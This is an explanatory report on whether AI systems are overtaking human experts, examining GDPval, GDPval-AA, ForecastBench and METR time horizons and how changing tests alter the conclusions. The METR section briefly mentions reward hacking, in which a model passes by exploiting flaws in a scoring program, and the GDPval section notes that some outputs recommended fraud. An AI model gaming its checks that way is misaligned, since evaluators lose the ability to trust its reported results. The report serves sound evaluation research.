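# Will AI soon outperform human experts across many fields? The evidence, and the problem of changing tests

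## What it means for AI to outperform experts

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose and code, answer questions and carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and scientists use them in their work, but in many of these fields an expert still has to tell the model what to do and check the result before anyone relies on it. A much-discussed forecast is that this will soon end because artificial intelligence (AI) will do the experts' work better than they do.

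Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential progress of recent years continues. He called that continuation uncertain, though the trend has lasted ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded, saying that general-purpose AI should improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030 but that experts disagree about how much and how soon.

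The forecast assumes, first, that AI output in specialised fields is not yet good enough to use without an expert and, second, that AI is improving fast enough to remove that need soon. Watching people use AI at work today can do much to settle the first premise. Testing the second requires comparable measurements from several years. It also requires a reason to think those measurements track what experts now contribute, because someone can accept that test scores are rising and still doubt that workplaces will stop needing experts.

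### Better than whom, at what, and with what help

"Outperform experts" can mean several things, and some of them could come true many years before others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones also examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim.

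*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes rating AI systems against skilled adults. A system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the 50th percentile of these adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. Only people who have the skill count, so for written English the comparison group is literate, fluent adults. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for specialised work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 81.2% for people who have or are pursuing a PhD in the subject, and 21.9% for people at the same stage in other subjects.

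Other researchers use lower or higher standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The right standard depends on what the AI is for. A hospital that cannot hire enough radiologists would benefit from a system as good as the typical radiologist, but a mathematician stuck on a problem that nobody in the field has solved would gain little from a system as good as the typical mathematician.

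Morris and colleagues rate an AI's breadth separately from its skill. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as superhuman at its single task, and the general chatbots of 2023 as the lowest level of general AI. An occupation is broader than a single task but narrower than nearly all mental work, and it includes some tasks that nobody would think to put in a test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

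The comparison also depends on what help the human gets. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The same holds for lawyers and programmers who already work with AI every day. Experts with an AI system do not always do as well as the system alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, notes that AI alone can outperform people who have the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though clinical practice involves much more than such tasks.

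The most important comparison for the forecast is between an AI working alone and an expert working with the AI. As long as the expert and AI do better together, the expert's supervision improves the work. An AI that outperforms an unaided expert may still make mistakes that the expert can catch, so this result does not show that supervision has become useless.

### What expert supervision consists of

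Expert supervision has four parts: setting the task, checking the result, correcting it and taking responsibility for it. An AI model may do one part well and not another, as a case from Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, shows. In November 2026 he asked Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it engaging. The first version was accurate but dull. After a complaint, the model produced a children's game with bells to ring. Its explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered were confident but took no account of what Auden had said about the poems. The model corrected each fault in minutes but had identified none of them itself.

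So correcting the course took a person almost no work, but someone who knew what a good course looks like still had to check it. Mollick could not tell whether some of the faults came from the model or from his own instructions. A better model might ask more questions at the start, but clients discover some of what they want only when they see a draft.

In another trial that raised the question of responsibility, Mollick told the model to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and he found the plan plausible. He stopped the trial before the business could take on customers, partly because he worried it would charge them for a poor service. A more capable model would reduce that risk, but he would still have to answer to the customers if something went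 wrong.

Better AI could therefore remove the need for some parts of human supervision. Correcting looks the easiest to hand over. People can stop checking the output when they have good grounds to trust it, or when another system can check it reliably. Who is responsible depends on law, insurance and custom as much as on the AI's ability. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" more independent ways of using AI but doesn't determine which one people choose. In a driving test, for example, they say people may want no automation, however well cars can drive themselves.

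How much work it takes to check a result depends on the task. A verifiable task is one whose result a person or a program can check quickly and mechanically. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but a glance along the rows, columns and boxes shows whether the solution is right. Writing computer code that comes with tests is also a verifiable task, as is writing a mathematical proof for a proof-checking program. A judgment task is one where only a knowledgeable person can assess the quality of the result, or where the quality becomes clear only much later. For example, advice on whether to take a job may read beautifully but turn out three years later to have been terrible. An expert who supervises a judgment task may need nearly as much skill to check the work as to do it.

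### How researchers build a comparison

Most claims about AI and experts rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the written part of a driving test gives every candidate the same kind of questions and the same pass mark. It is cheap to run and its results are easy to compare, but it leaves out most of what happens on a road. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that places human and AI scores on one scale, warns that an expert-level score in its own results does not mean a model can replace the expert, because benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long back-and-forth of real work.

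A benchmark also becomes saturated when the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that this makes trends hard to study, because a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and models improve so quickly that each test is informative for only a short time.

To say that a model beats experts, researchers also need an expert baseline, the measured performance of skilled humans on the same tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, shows how much work a careful baseline takes. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as each other. The best attempt became the baseline, which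 set a demanding standard, although the experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results.

Few human baselines are reported in detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, calls for reports to state the human experts' fields of expertise, the statistical uncertainty of their scores, and any important differences between the test they took and the one the AI took.

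The omissions matter because different groups of experts get different scores. Besides the 81.2%, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a second expert score for GPQA Diamond, 69.7%, from PhD-level experts recruited by the AI company OpenAI. A model that scores 75% outperforms OpenAI's group but not the other.

The AI side of the comparison also varies, because a model's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The result alone doesn't show how much the harness contributed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such software for AI systems that predict world events. A program leads an ordinary model through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand parts of the work to helper programs. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general-purpose models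 only about six months behind these specialised systems.

### What can change between two measurements

Two comparisons of AI with human experts can have the same headline but differ in the tasks, the human standard, the AI system and its harness, the required success rate, and the wording of the claim.

The tasks and the human standard often change together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human needs. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The timings come from skilled professionals who start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who had worked on the same project for years would probably be faster, and would also spend much of the week on work that has no automatic score.

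In a forecasting tournament in the summer of 2026, the gap between humans and AI depended heavily on which AI systems were compared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional human forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Against a team of all 274 programs, the professionals led by about 12 points. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals placed above every program. Less than two weeks earlier, Alexander had written that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance, citing other contests. The two accounts are compatible because they compared different AI systems with different humans.

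The success rate required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A model whose code works half the time can still save a programmer an afternoon, but a pharmacist could not use a dosage calculator that was wrong once in fifty times. Wording also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

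An invented example combines all five. Suppose an accountancy firm tests one AI model on 100 tax returns and counts how many it gets right. In the first trial, the files are tidy, the model has a calculator and a searchable copy of the tax code, and the human score is the average of three accountants who work without AI or their usual software. The firm then repeats the trial four times, each time changing one thing from the first trial.

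| Change from the first trial | Model | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 80 |
| The human score is that of the best accountant | 88 | 91 |
| The accountants use their usual software and an AI assistant | 88 | 93 |
| The model loses its calculator and tax code | 71 | 80 |
| The files are real ones, with receipts missing | 55 | 74 |

The same model wins the first trial and loses the other four. Each set-up is defensible, and a newspaper could report any of them as a test of AI against accountants. The result also depends on the required success rate. If the firm will send out unchecked returns only when 99 in 100 are right, neither the model nor the accountants meet that standard in any trial, which is a good reason to have a second person read each return. And if the claim is that AI can do an accountant's job, none of these trials tests it, because none involves phoning a client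 about a missing receipt or explaining a return to a tax inspector.

The same table shows how changing the test could distort a timeline. If the firm had used the untidy files one year and the tidy ones the next, the model's score would have risen from 55 to 88 even though the model had not improved.

In November 2026 Mollick judged that Fable 5.2 often worked at the level of a human expert and was "almost" AGI by his computer-based definition. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability.

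## Blind comparisons with the work of professionals

Epoch AI judged those six models by the standard it expects of its own staff, and another employer might have set a higher or lower one. A blind comparison needs no agreed standard. A professional receives two pieces of work on the same task, one by a person and one by an AI model, and decides which is better without knowing who made which. The model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, is about the most direct measure of whether AI does a piece of work better than an expert did.

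### How GDPval works

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, OpenAI chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. To identify computer work, it had GPT-4o label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The list includes lawyers, software developers and financial analysts, but also private detectives, concierges and registered nurses, whose tasks in the test involve documents rather than patients.

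People with at least four years of experience in the job, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each writer turned real work into a request, usually with files attached, and supplied a finished deliverable. In one example from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to use a document of steps and a document of screenshots to produce a branded PDF explaining how to book guest houses. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times before it joined the full set of 1,320. The median task takes a professional four hours, though a few take weeks.

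The main results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and OpenAI has published the requests and files for them. Each model attempts every task three times and three people grade each attempt, which makes almost 2,000 comparisons per model. The graders work in the occupation the task comes from. They see the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables and write down their reasons. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

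The blinding is imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style unchanged, which could reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader's views about AI could therefore have influenced their judgments.

### The results since 2025

In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI created the test, so a competitor's coming first is some reason to trust the grading. OpenAI's own models were improving quickly. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0%.

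The 47.6% includes ties, which makes it easy to misread. If a model and a professional are equally good, and graders call one comparison in five a tie, each wins 40% and ties 20%, so both score 60%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean equality, although the conference poster draws its "parity line" there. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, lists wins separately from wins plus ties. When only the combined figure is available, it is safer to subtract it from 100% to find how often graders thought the human's work was better. For Claude Opus 4.1, that was 52.4% of comparisons.

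That had changed by the 2026 conference. The poster reports roughly 74% wins and ties for the top model, which it doesn't name, so professionals were clearly better only about a quarter of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues' abstract for the same conference still describes the best models as "approaching industry experts", which fits the older results better than the new ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a higher figure, 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5, along with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it doesn't specify whether professionals or software did the grading, so the 74% is the latest figure that clearly comes from human graders. Either way, on short, well-described computer tasks, professionals now judge the AI's work to be at least as good as an experienced colleague's more often than not.

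The averages combine very different results. In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* identified government work as the area where Claude was about as good as a person. Results for single occupations varied at least as much, but each is based on only five tasks, so one unusual task can shift a result by a fifth of the total. That makes them too unreliable to guide a choice of career.

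Results also varied by file format. Claude did best on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. This may partly reflect the jobs involved, because plain text and slide decks come from different occupations. Task length had a more regular effect. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions in full. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to turn each page into an image and look at it before submitting. They also had it make four versions and let another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. The black squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points with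 no change to the model. That increase is about the same as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April, so a gap of that size between two models may be due to the harness.

### GDPval-AA: models rated against each other

Paying professionals for an hour per comparison is expensive, and AI companies release new models every few weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader as a cheaper substitute. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was built on GPT-5 and did worse when judging work by the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that AI models tend to favour their own output.

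Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the 220 public tasks in its own harness and has AI judges compare two models' deliverables for the same task. It calls this test GDPval-AA. The judges usually don't see any human work. The company turns thousands of their verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten times for every loss. The comparisons determine only the differences between ratings, so someone has to choose a reference point for the scale.

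That decision has changed more than once. In the first version of GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That score did not show whether GPT-5.2 was better or worse than a professional. For version 2, in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tied the scale to human work, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives the human level as about 1,000. For a few months, GDPval-AA scores therefore showed how models compared with people.

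That comparison disagrees with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, lists version 2 ratings of 1,748 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 962 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If humans stand at 1,000, GPT-5.5 should beat them about 19 times in 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro should lose to them slightly more often than it wins. In OpenAI's own April figures, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, a less lopsided result, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 67.3% of the time. Unless more than a third of Gemini's comparisons were ties, the April figures put it above the professionals and the July ratings put it below them. The judges and the harness could both account for this. The disagreement complicates a timeline, because the same model can be above or below the human level depending on who runs the test.

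Version 2.1 of GDPval-AA dropped the human reference. The scale now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 and rates other models relative to it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of three AI judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decides each comparison. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, whose newest entries date from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so any of the three could be the best.

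If next year's leading model reaches a rating of 2,000, AI judges will have preferred its work to that of other models more often. It may also have moved further ahead of professionals, but the rating can't establish that, because a model could gain the same points through habits that AI judges like and lawyers or accountants don't care about. One advantage of win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues listed is that stronger models could replace the human baseline once the human became too easy to beat. That replacement keeps the test useful for choosing between models, but finding out when AI overtakes experts requires a comparison with humans.

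A relative rating can also fall when a model gets better at other things. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA but about 90 points higher on a separate test of long office projects. It took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps it stopped work too early, or perhaps the judges reward visible effort. The tables on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, include no GDPval result of either kind.

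### What a win leaves out

GDPval gives the model a full description of each task, the right files and one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues call this a limitation. To test its effect, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. However, graders thought 89% of the original requests were about as clear and detailed as requests in real work, and reviewers rated the tasks as highly representative of their jobs.

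Both can be true in an office where someone competent writes the briefs. But that person is usually an expert, and writing the briefs is part of supervising the work. A high win rate is good evidence that AI can do the work between the brief and the final check, but much weaker evidence that the brief and the check are unnecessary.

The test also has no client who might change their mind halfway through or reject the first draft. It leaves out tasks that depend on talking to people, unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues say they are working on more interactive versions. Trials on real paid projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, get closer to these conditions.

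A third difficulty is that graders record which work they prefer, not whether it is correct. They spend an hour or two on work that takes most of a day to produce, so they can't check everything. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance and GPT-5 for accurate calculations and following instructions, and Claude won overall. Patwardhan and colleagues consider it a strength that graders judge more than correctness, since style and structure count in professional work. But an error in a spreadsheet is harder to see than a bad font. Artificial Analysis addresses this in its test of long office projects by giving separate scores for the quality of the analysis, the presentation and how well the work meets a list of factual requirements.

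The graders' 71% agreement is lower than it sounds, because two graders who tossed coins would score 50%. The formula gives full credit when two graders choose the same winner, half credit when one calls a tie, and none when they choose opposite winners. Agreement was lowest for the best models, whose work was hardest to tell from a professional's. So as models improve, each verdict carries less information, and it takes more verdicts to show a real difference.

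A win means only that the model's work was better than the other piece, which may have been poor. Losses vary even more. Patwardhan and colleagues took the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals how bad its work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the new graders thought the model's work was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered work such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.

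Those 3% make up less than 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, and each one lowers its win rate no more than a loss over a dull layout does. An employer would fire a bookkeeper who recommended fraud in one week out of 100, even if the bookkeeper wrote better reports than a colleague in 85 of the other weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their cost estimates don't capture catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive, and their estimate of time saved assumes that an expert reviews every deliverable.

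Other scoring rules are stricter. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a single serious fabrication, such as content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This is closer to how a law firm would judge the work. GDPval's organisers could report the rate of catastrophic work next to the win rate for each new model. That rate would be more useful than the win rate to anyone deciding whether to stop checking a model's work.

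### Forecasting, where events settle the score

Some expert work can be compared without relying on anyone's taste. A forecaster gives the probability of an event, such as an election result or a rise in unemployment, and the forecast can later be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI models this way. It takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. The models answer before the outcome exists, so it can't be in their training data. Members of the public have also answered some of the questions, as have superforecasters, who are people selected for their exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

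The usual measure is the Brier score, which takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a more cautious 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Because of the squaring, confident errors are penalized far more than slight ones, so the Brier score, unlike a win rate, reflects how bad an error was.

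In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Those figures are more than a year old, and Alexander says AI forecasters have since caught up with the best humans.

For each question, ForecastBench scores the median of the superforecasters' answers, so the human figure is not the score of a typical superforecaster. An invented case shows how much this can matter. Three forecasters answer three questions, and all three events happen.

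| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Median of the three | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |
| AI model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.09 |

The model easily beats each forecaster but loses to their median, because each person blunders on a different question and the median discards those blunders. Real forecasters make more similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it works in the same direction. Whether AI counts as better than superforecasters could therefore depend on whether it is compared with an individual or a panel.

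A government department that already pays for a panel's combined forecast should compare the AI with the panel, while a company that would otherwise hire one good forecaster should compare it with one. A test of whether people or machines forecast better should compare a group of people with a group of models, because running a model fifty times or pooling several models costs very little compared with hiring fifty experts. The summer 2026 tournament came close to this with its two teams of ten.

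## Tests graded by how long a task takes a human

On GDPval, models' win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, based its time horizons on a similar pattern. A time horizon rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a human. Models soon score near the maximum on an ordinary benchmark, but a scale in minutes and hours can rate both weak and strong models.

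METR first published its chart of time horizons in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. People use the chart to argue that AI can already do long tasks and that the length of the tasks it can do is growing exponentially. The evidence for this growth has held up better than the evidence for any particular task length.

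### From timed tasks to a time horizon

For most of 2026 the test had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail.

METR hires professionals and times them doing the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

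The model then attempts each task six to eight times, with software that lets it use tools. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of completing the task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. Its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from ten hours to twenty. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve predicts:

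success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Each model has its own h and β, chosen to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p, as METR explains in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions:

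horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every task at its horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

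Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the system either passed every time or failed every time. If the attempts were independent, the figure should have been about 60%. A model that fails a task will therefore often fail it again when rerun. An expert who could recognise in advance which tasks a model always fails could hand over the others with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

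### Is a 50% success rate too low?

A common objection is that hardly anyone would employ a person who failed half the time, so a 50% horizon doesn't reflect the reliability that real work requires. The formula can be used to calculate how much difference a stricter standard would make.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84, and the curve gives the following task lengths.

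| Success rate | Length of task, in human time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 1 hour 10 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 95% | about half an hour | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | calculated from the curve |

So a model's 50% horizon can be two working days while the tasks it almost never fails are only a few minutes long. This makes the 50% horizon a poor guide to which work needs no checking. The objection is correct on that point, but it matters less when a program can catch the failures, because a failure then only means another attempt.

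METR doesn't measure 95% or 99% horizons, and the calculated figures depend heavily on the curve's slope. Suppose the model's 50% horizon was really 24 hours and its 80% horizon was unchanged. The model would be better at very long tasks, but the shallower curve would make it look less reliable on very short ones, and its 99% horizon would fall from four minutes to under two.

METR showed a related problem with real data by taking the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

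METR gives two reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on faulty tasks. The second reason is convincing, because if the scoring program wrongly failed correct answers on three of the 228 tasks, a perfect model would score below 99%.

The second reason is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring a higher success rate would delay the trend but not stop it. On the Mythos curve, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours nearly eight doublings after the 50% horizon did, or a little over two years at the latest pace. But the similar growth is weaker evidence than it looks because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, the two horizons aren't fully independent, since both come from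 the same two-parameter curve.

Even human experts would have trouble meeting a 99% standard on long tasks. METR's March note mentions research in which people made a mistake on one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an online post whose title is a joke about this problem, argues that using the same success rate for every task length understates progress towards human level. If skilled people complete only 60% of very long tasks, a model that completes 60% has matched them, although its 80% horizon may still be short. The post's estimate of when AI would match people on software tasks moved from early to late 2026 with a stronger human baseline.

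### How the task suite changed

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. The leading models' 50% horizon on those tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which means it slightly more than tripled per year.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* made the first major revision, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53, which left 228 tasks. The removed and altered tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or flaws that a model could exploit. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

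GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 version on the old suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. Progress therefore appeared faster on the new suite, although the models had not changed.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

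The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time changed from 165 to 131 days, which means growth of about sevenfold a year instead of less than fivefold. A change of that size could be due to chance if the two suites were separate samples of tasks, but most of the tasks are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends.

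The choice of starting year makes an even larger difference. On either suite, the doubling time since 2024 is roughly half the doubling time since 2019. Progress could really be accelerating, but the shorter period also contains fewer models, so one unusual model has more influence on the estimate.

METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks, the new software lowered the estimate for OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes most such differences to chance, though o3 did significantly better with the old software. Across the full revision, the changes to the tasks affected the estimates more than the change in software did.

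In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

By then the test suite was running out of tasks that were difficult for the best models. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The next month Opus 4.6 came out, and its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, didn't take that number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Cotra counted 14 that Opus 4.6 could solve at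 least some of the time.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, only 5 of the 228 tasks took a human 16 hours or longer, and none took more than 30. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, but like any other benchmark, it saturates when models can solve nearly all of the longest tasks.

In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some judgment tasks on which the models did badly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can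 complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The new figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives 46 hours by September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different test suites and the wide range for Opus 4.6 already included a working week.

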